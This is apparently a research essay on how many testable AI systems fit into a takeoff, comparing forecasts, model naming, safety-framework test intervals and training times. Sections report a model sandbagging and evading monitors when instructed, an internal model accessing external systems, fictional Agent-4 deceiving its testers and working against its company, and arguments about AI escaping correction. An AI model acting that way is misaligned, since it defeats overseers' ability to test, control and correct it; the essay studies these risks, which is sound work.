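AI 2027 has a range because its model used different values of *r* at different points. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked out a value of about 4 from their assumption that five years of human research separate an automated median researcher from a SAR. That would give a ratio of 0.59.

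Small differences between ratios have large effects if they persist. At a constant ratio of 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first one. At 0.89 they would take 9 times as long, and at 0.97 about 30 times. Mistaking Forethought's 0.97 for a ratio between doublings of uplift would make its feedback loop look about three times slower than it is. In Forethought's simulation, though, the acceleration is too brief for that difference to build up fully.

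Even the converted ratios don't rank the forecasts by speed. The AI Futures Project's ratio of 1.2 leaves out growing compute, better coding and the limits of intelligence, so its simulated takeoffs are faster than takeoffs with the same ratio in AI 2027's model. The doublings also cover different amounts of progress. At Forethought's median inputs, uplift doubles after about half an order of magnitude of effective compute, but research taste takes about 1.2 orders of magnitude to double in the AI Futures Project's model. Calculating a time from a ratio also requires the length of the first doubling.

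The AI Futures Project also objects to Forethought's unit because it considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural measure than the quality of research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. If research is similar, no number of ordinary researchers could replace a sufficiently capable one. Forethought's labour units then could not be converted at a fixed rate into ability far above the human range, and the conversion from 0.97 to 0.89 would hold only while extra copies can make up for lower quality.

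## Named generations and what counts as a separate system

Even when forecasts use common units, they give an amount of progress rather than a number of systems. To count systems, a forecaster has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The obvious method is to count named generations, which are models that get a new name or version number, either from a developer or in a scenario. This worked fairly well for OpenAI's early models.

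### When a generation was a unit

OpenAI trained each whole-number GPT model up to GPT-4 with about 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Nearly all of that compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A reader could therefore treat one GPT generation as two orders of magnitude of training compute.

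GPT generations were less regular in time and effective compute than in raw compute. GPT-2 followed GPT-1 after 8 months, but GPT-4 followed GPT-3 after 33, and algorithms kept improving between releases. If each of these steps used 100 times more raw compute and efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute rose about 200-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and about 2,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Another hundredfold step was too expensive when people began to expect it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that the step would have taken 800,000 H100 chips running for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

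OpenAI probably meant GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, to be GPT-5. Six months later, it gave the name GPT-5 to a model trained with less compute. In between, the company had concentrated on post-training, the stage after pre-training, where new reinforcement learning methods had made compute much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on the new kind of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to match a model that used to need $200 million. OpenAI could not easily apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had.

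GPT-5 still looked like a new generation when judged by benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored far above the previous whole-number model. Some users were disappointed with GPT-5 anyway, probably because they compared it with the latest of several models OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

Generations of OpenAI's reasoning models differed in size from these. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research treated tenfold as the likely step for later models. A tenfold increase in one stage of training is not comparable with a hundredfold increase in nearly all of it. Anthropic's model generations don't follow a regular step in compute either. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5 ×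 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. By these estimates, compute did not increase from 3.5 to 3.7, then rose about fourfold from 3.7 to 4.

### The names of 2026

In 2026, one version number could cover several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna less than three weeks later. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra followed, and then GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI thus introduced seven model names under the number 6 in 75 days.

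Anthropic gave one underlying model two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Version numbers also don't match between companies, since Google's Gemini 4 competes with GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Step | Time between releases | What is known about its size |
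|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 months | About 100 times the training compute |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | Less training compute than GPT-4.5; a large gain on benchmarks |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 months | The system card gives no amount of compute |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5 months | 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at under a third of the cost |

The last row uses figures that OpenAI gave at the launch, reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Much of that step was a fall in price. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even if it did, that would not restore the old unit, because "more than GPT-4.5" could mean twice as much or fifty times as much.

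### Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it develops a series of numbered agents. The names mark stages in the story, and three of them cover the whole takeoff from superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| System | Arrives in the scenario | Milestone | Relation to the system before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | None; research on algorithms goes 50% faster | Bigger training run |
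| Agent-2 | January 2027 | None; research on algorithms goes three times as fast | Further training that never stops |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | SC | New ways of reasoning and learning |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Starts as a copy of Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher, then ASI | New architecture, which Agent-4 designs |

Kokotajlo and Lifland date the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to August, a month before the chapter that introduces Agent-4. They date ASI to December, a month after the superintelligent AI researcher, so the name Agent-5 covers both of these later milestones.

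Agent-2 is the hardest to count because OpenBrain updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-1 already goes through frequent partial retraining. The scenario also leaves out some releases for brevity, and according to its notes, OpenBrain would release models more often than the story shows. The five named agents are therefore stages of the story, and OpenBrain would have built more than five systems.

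### Releases, training runs and checkpoints

Outsiders can count public releases most easily, but these leave out the systems that matter most in a takeoff. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 internal and releases only Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version, in July 2027. The British government's AI testers see nothing before then because their agreement covers models "before deployment", which OpenBrain takes to mean external deployment. Real releases can also happen in stages. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and later released it more widely.

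Internal deployments are a better match for takeoff forecasts, since a system starts to speed up research when the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate decision. For Astra, it introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model has to pass these tests before internal use, and OpenAI then restricted access to Astra for a period before most staff could use it as a coding agent. Outsiders usually learn about internal deployments only if the company reports them.

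Counting completed training runs would not always separate the named systems, though it would tie the count to physical events. Agent-2's training never finishes, and Agent-4 has the same pre-training as Agent-3, so the step from SC to SAR involves no new pre-training run. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were a milder case. Redwood Research thought their underlying models were not very different and most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

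At the other extreme, a forecaster could count checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A single run can produce thousands, and most differ very little from their neighbours, but the exceptions can matter. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and abandoned tasks. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them.

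### What the law treats as a new model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified". "Deploy" means giving outsiders access, so OpenBrain would not have to publish a report on Agent-4 while it kept the model in-house. But large developers do have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

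The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Under that rule, Agent-3 and Agent-4 would probably be one model, even though only Agent-4 can replace the best human researchers.

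The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, which they can define by time, compute or stage of development. They also generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the Californian law and the European code. It covers OpenAI's released models, and it covers some internal models only for the risk that they might get around human oversight.

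### How much progress before the next test

Safety frameworks used to come closer to a standard unit, because they required new tests after a fixed amount of progress, called an evaluation interval. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

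| | Interval in effective compute | Intervals completed in a hundredfold increase | Length of each interval at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 6 | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 | 6.5 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 2 | 8.4 months |

METR's inputs imply the growth rate in the last column. If the rate of progress in orders of magnitude doubled, each interval would last half as long, so tests would keep up with a takeoff automatically. Intervals fixed by the calendar would not shorten. If AI speeds up software research 25-fold, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of a SAR, three months between tests would contain more than six years of progress at the human-only rate.

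All three companies have since moved away from these numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute interval and requires tests for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also requires them for major changes in how people can use an existing model, and for minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI can choose a checkpoint to test during development if it expects severe risks before release, and an internal safety group decides unclear cases. Google DeepMind promised periodic tests in its February 2025 revision but didn't give a number. Anthropic kept a fourfold interval in its October 2024 policy, but since February 2026 it has relied on risk reports, due every three to six months.

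Effective compute had become a poor trigger for tests. OpenAI noted in the 2025 framework that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often and with less training. It is easier to agree on whether a company is about to release such a model than on whether the model represents a twofold or a fourfold increase in effective compute. But with tests tied to releases, a company can now make a lot of progress between tests without breaking a numerical rule. The rules may also change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

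### Defining an evaluable system

Names, releases and training runs all fail to show how often a developer can learn from one system before building the next. An evaluable system is one that meets three conditions:

1. It stays fixed long enough for someone to test it.
2. It differs from the last system counted by a stated step.
3. The test results arrive in time to affect its successor.

How long a system has to stay fixed depends on the test. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, which it can run on every model its framework covers, from "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or extended attacks by human experts. A model that changes every week might stay fixed long enough for the automated tests but not for a laboratory study. Which parts of the system have to stay fixed also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 count as one system in a test of the underlying model's values,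 but as two in a test of whether the safeguards stop someone from getting help with a cyberattack.

The step can be in any unit that suits the forecast, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute or five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No step is the correct one, but a count of systems can't be interpreted without one, because a twofold step gives twice as many systems as a fourfold step for the same progress.

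OpenAI's test results for Astra arrived in time to change how the company handled that model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reports that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities. OpenAI released the model 27 days later. By then it had encrypted Astra's checkpoints, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. To satisfy the third condition, the results also have to reach the people building the next model before it is too late to change the design.

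In AI 2027, outside evaluators have much less time. They receive Agent-3-mini one week before its release and find it extremely dangerous. By then the full Agent-3 has been doing OpenBrain's research for about four months, and Agent-4 is about two months away. People also need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so even a long test would cover only a small sample of its work.

### Three difficult cases

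Agent-2 could meet the first condition even though it changes every day, because OpenBrain could save a copy and test that while the original continued to learn. Suppose a test takes one month. If Agent-2 needs six months to improve by the stated step, the results will still describe the current version fairly well. If it needs only two weeks, the current version will be two steps ahead by the time the results arrive. A continuously updated model therefore provides at most one evaluable system per step, and fewer if testing and responding take longer than a step.

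A thousand near-identical checkpoints count as one system, because no two neighbours differ by the stated step. If a model starts to deceive its testers during training, the checkpoints can still show when that began, and perhaps which data caused it. Whether checkpoints count as near-identical depends on how they behave, and the time between them is a poor guide. If the last-minute changes to GPT-6.2 had been large enough, the version reviewers tried and the version OpenAI released would have been two systems, and the first would have existed too briefly to test thoroughly.

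Similar models from two companies are harder to classify. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the ECI in September 2026, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate. With a step of five points, they count as one system. Testing both shows whether a fault comes from one company's training or tends to appear in any model that capable, but it doesn't show how the next level of ability will behave. The second model is therefore best treated as a repeat of the same experiment. The repeat helps only if the companies share what they find, and a company may withhold important details, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

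A forecaster counting chances for the whole industry should count levels of ability and report separately how many companies tested a model at each level. Adding up every company's models would make a race among many companies look safer than a single careful project, only because the race produces more models.

### The case that lessons carry over

Developers reuse what they learn from one model on the next. OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads. It generates attacks with an automated agent and adds them to the training. In its internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. OpenAI also checked that Astra could withstand attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker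 that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply memorised the right responses.

Companies can learn from accidents too. eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. This is apparently what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, after the platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI tightened restrictions on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger measures that followed, including training models to respect safety restrictions and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

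Astra also received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. If developers can keep halving such problems with each system, a takeoff with more systems that can be evaluated should be safer.

The same system card gives evidence against extrapolating this. Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. So a method that worked on one model worked less well on the next, even though the next model's measured behaviour was better. The improvement is also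 hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI considers better aligned may be a warning sign. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits the evaluations, and that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### The first system that can escape correction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a long series of successful tests leaves out the case that matters, in which an AI can overpower its developers. The developers can no longer retrain such an AI, so their methods have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can only partly reproduce the conditions the probe will face, and they can't reach it to repair it after launch.

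The argument holds even if the first AI that could get away with acting on different values is only slightly more capable than the one before. It would still have options that the earlier AI lacked. A weaker AI that wants something its developers don't has good reason to cooperate, since they would otherwise catch it and retrain it. Good behaviour from a weaker AI is therefore weak evidence of good values. Once an AI could get away with acting on different values, it no longer has that reason to cooperate, and no earlier test could have given it a real opportunity to do otherwise.

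AI 2027 describes how this might happen. OpenBrain sets traps for Agent-4 to see whether it will misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching. The traps are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. Researchers also can't check its reasoning as they could with earlier models, because from Agent-3 onwards the models reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. Agent-3 lies to please its users, whereas Agent-4 works against the company, so experience with Agent-3 would not have revealed Agent-4's motives. The scenario is fiction and can't show that the argument is right, but it identifies which lessons would have to carry over.

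One reply, similar to an objection Clara Collier made in a review of the book, is that the argument does need a large jump in ability. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the final correctable one should be a good guide to the first uncorrectable one, and some systems should try to escape before they can succeed. Their failed attempts would be clear warnings. But a small step in ability can produce a large change in behaviour if an AI is waiting for an opportunity, so this reply works best for AIs that are impulsive or poor judges of their own chances.

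AI control researchers, who design safeguards that hold even if a model is trying to defeat them, have a different reply. They argue that whether an AI can escape correction depends on its surroundings as well as its ability. Better monitoring, stricter limits on access and help from weaker but more trustworthy models can keep a system correctable when it otherwise wouldn't be. Developers could then study more capable systems while mistakes were still reversible, and use those systems to improve the safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this only postpones the first real attempt. The delay could still be valuable, because developers could evaluate more systems before reaching the dangerous one, and the last system they evaluated would be more like it.

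The two sides disagree less about lessons like those from prompt injection. A developer can stage a realistic attack on any model, see whether it succeeds and try again. Hidden motives are harder to test for, because the test depends on the AI not knowing it is being tested. A takeoff with twenty evaluable systems might give developers twenty good chances to improve resistance to attack, but far fewer to find out what a model would do with real power.

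Results can also arrive in time to affect the next system without changing what the developer does. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team collects circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks the leadership to stop using it. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and in one of the scenario's two endings OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 still counts as an evaluable system in that ending, because the results could have affected Agent-5. The number of evaluable systems is therefore an upper limit on how many times a developer will change course.

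## From forecasts to counts of systems

The total amount of progress in a takeoff and the takeoff's length both limit how many evaluable systems it can include, because each system has to be a stated step ahead of the last and developers need time to train and test it. To calculate the number of systems from a forecast that gives both the amount of progress and the length, the reader still has to choose the size of the step and estimate how long training and testing take.

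### Three limits on the count

Suppose a takeoff covers *D* orders of magnitude of effective compute in *T* months. Let *s* be the step between systems in orders of magnitude, *L* the length of a training run and *C* the length of a test cycle, both in months. If the developer trains one system at a time, then:

count ≤ the smallest of *D*/*s*, *T*/*L* and *T*/*C*

The last limit applies when a developer finishes testing each system before it starts training the next. A cycle then includes both training and testing, so three months of training and one month of tests make a four-month cycle. A developer who starts the next run during the tests saves some time, but the results arrive too late to affect that run's basic design.

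A fourfold step is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so four orders of magnitude contain about 7 such steps. The table gives the results for other step sizes, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Step between systems | Four orders of magnitude | Six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13 | 20 |
| 4-fold | 7 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 5 | 8 |
| 100-fold | 2 | 3 |

The first three steps are the evaluation intervals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used, and the last is the old step between GPT generations. On Greenblatt's conversion, four orders of magnitude is a little less than the distance from the best human researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and six is about the distance from a superhuman coder (SC) to a SIAR. These counts include the system that starts the takeoff but leave out the one that ends it, because its test results can't affect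 any later system in the takeoff.

AI 2027's median takeoff lasts 13 months, long enough for three complete four-month cycles. Its converted distance is about 13 orders of magnitude, which is about 22 fourfold steps or at least 6 hundredfold steps. Time is therefore the tighter limit, and the count is 3 with either step size.

The result is different for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Open Philanthropy's median is three years to cross this gap, which spans four orders of magnitude. Nine four-month cycles fit into three years, but the gap contains only 7 fourfold steps, so progress limits the count to 7. With twofold steps, the gap would contain 13, and time would limit the count to 9.

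Time becomes the tighter limit once AI improves by more than one step per cycle. With fourfold steps and four-month cycles, this happens when effective compute grows more than 64-fold a year. METR's modelling inputs imply only 13-fold growth. But if Anthropic's recent doubling of its pace applies to effective compute, growth would be 169-fold, and the company would already exceed one step per cycle.

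### How long training runs take

Epoch AI's list of training times gives 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 and 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading runs it lists after that took about as long as GPT-4's. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 100 days, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in 89, and xAI trained Grok 3 in 90, although Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. The list ends in July 2025.

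Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. It expected the trend to reach 8.6 months, the longest worthwhile run, around May 2027. At that rate, a run in December 2026 would take about seven and a half months. But training time stayed at about three months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, which is a reason to doubt this extrapolation.

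The longest worthwhile run depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more computing time, but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. Each extra month adds a smaller percentage to a run that is already long, while the cost of starting a month earlier stays the same. The two balance when the run's length in years is 1 divided by the combined growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware's performance for its price improves 1.35-fold, which gives:

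1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

During a takeoff, software improves faster, so the longest worthwhile run gets shorter. The same formula gives about 40 days if algorithms improve 8 times faster, which is Forethought's median for the speedup when AI takes over research. It gives 13 days if they improve 25 times faster, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A developer would have a strong reason to shorten its runs even without worrying about falling behind a rival.

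Some new systems may not need a full training run. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, less time than any leading training run from 2023 to 2025 took. OpenAI may have started a new run well before releasing GPT-6 Astra, or it may have trained the existing model further.

### How long tests take

Release dates give a rough idea of how long developers test their systems. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, 42 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after reporting early test results. Companies also use this time to build safeguards and prepare the launch, so the tests themselves may be shorter. But some tests continue after release, and the researchers building the next model need time to act on the results.

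The table adds six weeks of testing to each of several training run lengths and counts only complete cycles, because an unfinished test can't affect the next system.

| Training run | Full cycle | Cycles in 13 months | Cycles in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, tests only | 6 weeks | 9 | 26 |
| 30 days | 72 days | 5 | 15 |
| 100 days | 142 days | 2 | 7 |
| 150 days | 192 days | 2 | 5 |
| 7.5 months | 9 months | 1 | 4 |
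| 8.6 months | 10 months | 1 | 3 |

A note in *AI 2027* gives 150 days as the time its fictional company would need for a run of 10²⁸ operations. The 7.5-month run length is extrapolated from Epoch AI's trend.

In a 13-month takeoff with 100-day training runs, shortening the tests to 27 days would raise the count of systems from 2 to 3. Starting each run without waiting for the previous system's tests to finish would have the same effect. Neither change helps much, because training takes up most of the cycle. Testing takes up a larger share when runs are shorter, reaching three-quarters of the cycle with a 13-day run and six weeks of tests.

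Developers could also use AI to speed up the tests. AI can read transcripts and generate attacks in parallel, but testers who want to know, for example, how a model behaves over a month-long project may have to wait for it to do one. Suppose AI can't shorten half of a six-week test. Even if it did the other half instantly, the test would still take three weeks.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work discover almost nothing more than one would. Testing is partly research of this kind, because testers have to think of new ways a system might fail, and a thousand copies of an AI tester might all think of the same ones.

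### Retraining in Forethought's models

Training time affects the length of takeoff as well as the number of systems that fit into it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, divides AI progress into improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, a company has to do both twice as fast.

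Better AI makes software research faster. On Forethought's rough estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. To make retraining faster, a company has to give up some improvement in ability. It can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half as long if the company can spread the work across enough chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Very fast takeoffs slow down more, because if one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

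This adjustment barely changes the results of Forethought's main simulation. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one rises from 56% to 57%, and the chance of fitting in ten years rises from 17% to 19%. One reason is that the figure of five doublings applies to a takeoff with fairly strong feedback, where the returns to research are 2.5. At the overall median of 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace doubled, so one more doubling makes little difference. The chances probably rise because a company can go back to longer runs when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

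Forethought's spreadsheet models show a much longer delay. They start with an AI that has just automated AI research, when algorithms are already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The equations represent a completed takeoff as software improving without limit, and the table gives the number of months until that point. Real software would reach some limit first.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
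|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The note's two methods give different results because they assume different things about the period before takeoff. In the simple calculation, companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over. In the 100-day version of the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly while companies are still using long runs. Retraining is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a sudden takeoff than to a gradual one.

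A longer training run lengthens both takeoff and each cycle, so its effects on the number of cycles partly cancel. In the middle row, if tests last six weeks and later runs take as long as the first, a 100-day run gives 3 complete cycles in a 16-month takeoff, while a 30-day run gives 4 in a 10-month takeoff. The company with shorter runs therefore has a faster takeoff but slightly more chances to learn. However, the spreadsheet models continuous retraining, so the developer would have to save copies of the AI and test those, as with AI 2027's Agent-2.

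Under Forethought's rule, testing can also become the main limit on how quickly a developer produces new systems. Runs halve in length whenever the pace of progress doubles, so each run contains the same amount of progress however fast the takeoff becomes, but the rule doesn't shorten tests. Suppose the first run takes 90 days and each new system brings exactly enough progress to double the pace. The first six runs then take 90, 45, 22.5, 11.3, 5.6 and 2.8 days, or just under six months in total. If the developer tests each system for 30 days before starting the next run, the same six systems take almost a year. A developer in a hurry could save about half of that time by not waiting for the tests.

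### Training runs in the AI Futures Model

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model has explicitly simulated the leading AI's training run, which slows its predicted takeoff somewhat. Halstead cites retraining as an example of a delay the team had overlooked, and suspects there are others.

The change resulted from the project's work on its scenario *AI 2040*, for which it also produced a takeoff forecast. Simulating training runs lets the team estimate how much governments could slow AI by restricting compute. A developer with fewer chips has to train for longer or settle for a smaller model. A forecasting model that assumes software improvements take effect immediately omits this part of the delay.

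The explicit training run also helps with counting systems. A reader with access to the individual simulations could count the runs completed during takeoff, instead of dividing the length of takeoff by an assumed run length.

### Counting by stage

A total doesn't show when in the takeoff the systems appear. Splitting AI 2027's takeoff into its three stages shows how unevenly they can be spaced. The months in the table are the gaps between the median dates, and the orders of magnitude come from the conversion based on Greenblatt's rate.

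| Stage | Months | Orders of magnitude | Fourfold steps | Four-month cycles | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 30-fold |
| SAR to SIAR | 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 40,000-fold |
| SIAR to ASI | 5 | 6.9 | 11 | 1 | 8-million-fold |

Each stage has one cycle, but the lessons have to carry over a much larger gap in the later stages. The SC and a system tested about four months later would differ by a factor of about 30 in effective compute. In the next stage, two systems tested four months apart would differ by a factor of about 40,000. The final stage may be too short for even one cycle, since its median length is only about two months.

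Using totals can also overstate the count. Suppose developers need only one month per cycle, perhaps because they rely on automated tests and update the model without a full training run. The whole takeoff has time for 13 cycles and contains 22 fourfold steps, which suggests a count of 13. But the first stage contains only 2 steps, so its other two months of testing would mostly repeat earlier results. Developers can't save spare time in a slow stage for a fast one, so the count should use the smaller limit in each stage, which gives 2, 4 and 5, or 11 altogether.

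More of the well-tested systems come before the takeoff starts. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it goes through nearly four fourfold steps in two years, each taking more than six months. Developers would probably understand these systems better than any that followed. A forecast that starts at AC includes some of them, but one that starts at SC includes none. A later start point therefore lowers the count even if both forecasters expect the same future.

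New systems don't have to be concentrated at the beginning. In Forethought's run at its median inputs, software advances in the first 12 months by as much as it would in 4.4 years at the past rate, but takes another 16 months to advance by the next 1.6 years' worth. The first period fits three four-month cycles, so effective compute grows about 30-fold per cycle. The second fits four cycles, but effective compute grows by fewer than three fourfold steps over the whole period. Developers could therefore test more thoroughly as software approached its limit, if they still controlled the systems they had built during the faster period.

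### Carrying the probabilities through

Converting the median takeoff time into a number of systems gives only the median number. Lifland forecasts a 30% chance that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance within three years. If a new system arrives every four months, this means a 30% chance of at most 3 systems and a 60% chance of at most 9.

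Both percentages are minimums, because a 15-month takeoff falls outside the one-year forecast but still has room for only three complete cycles. A three-year or ten-year takeoff could also contain very few evaluable systems if the developer made large jumps or skipped tests. The remaining 40% is therefore the chance that takeoff lasts long enough for 9 or more systems, whether or not the developer builds and tests that many.

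AI 2027's forecast implies an even wider range. Its 80% interval for takeoff starts at three months, so there is at least a one in ten chance that developers won't complete even one four-month cycle. At the other end, takeoff continues past 2100, which leaves time for more than 200 cycles, but progress limits the count to about 22 fourfold steps. The 80% interval for the count is therefore 0 to about 22, even if the distance is known exactly.

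Averaging over such a range can be misleading. If 0, 3 and 21 systems are equally likely, the average is 8, but a safety plan that needs eight rounds of testing, one per system, would run out of time in two of the three cases. The probability of getting at least eight systems is more useful for judging such a plan.

The length of the cycle is uncertain too. Suppose a reader thinks four-month and eight-month cycles are equally likely, whatever the speed of takeoff. With eight-month cycles, developers can evaluate at most four systems in a takeoff of up to three years, so Lifland's forecast implies at least a 60% chance of four or fewer. With four-month cycles, that chance is at least 30%. Averaging the two gives at least a 45% chance that developers can evaluate no more than four systems during takeoff.

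### Which assumptions change the count most

The next table starts from AI 2027's median takeoff with fourfold steps, a four-month cycle and one company, which gives a count of 3 systems. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Range tried | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | Three months to past 2100 | 0 to 22 |
| Length of test cycle | Ten months to one month | 1 to 13 |
| Companies included | The leader alone, or the leader and three rivals | 3 to 7 |
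| Step between systems | 100-fold to 2-fold | 3 |
| Distance covered | Four to 13 orders of magnitude | 3 |

The count of systems depends most on the length of takeoff, which is also what forecasters disagree about most. The length of the test cycle matters second most. Developers have some control over it, since they can hire more testers, prepare tests in advance and decide how long to wait for results. The step and the distance take a lot of work to convert between forecasts, but they don't affect the count.

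The row for companies is based on *AI 2027*, which places the leader's competitors three to nine months behind it. Suppose three rivals are three, six and nine months behind, and each follows the leader's path. When the leader reaches ASI after 13 months, the rivals have been in takeoff for 10, 7 and 4 months. They have completed 2, 1 and 1 cycles, which brings the industry's total to 7.

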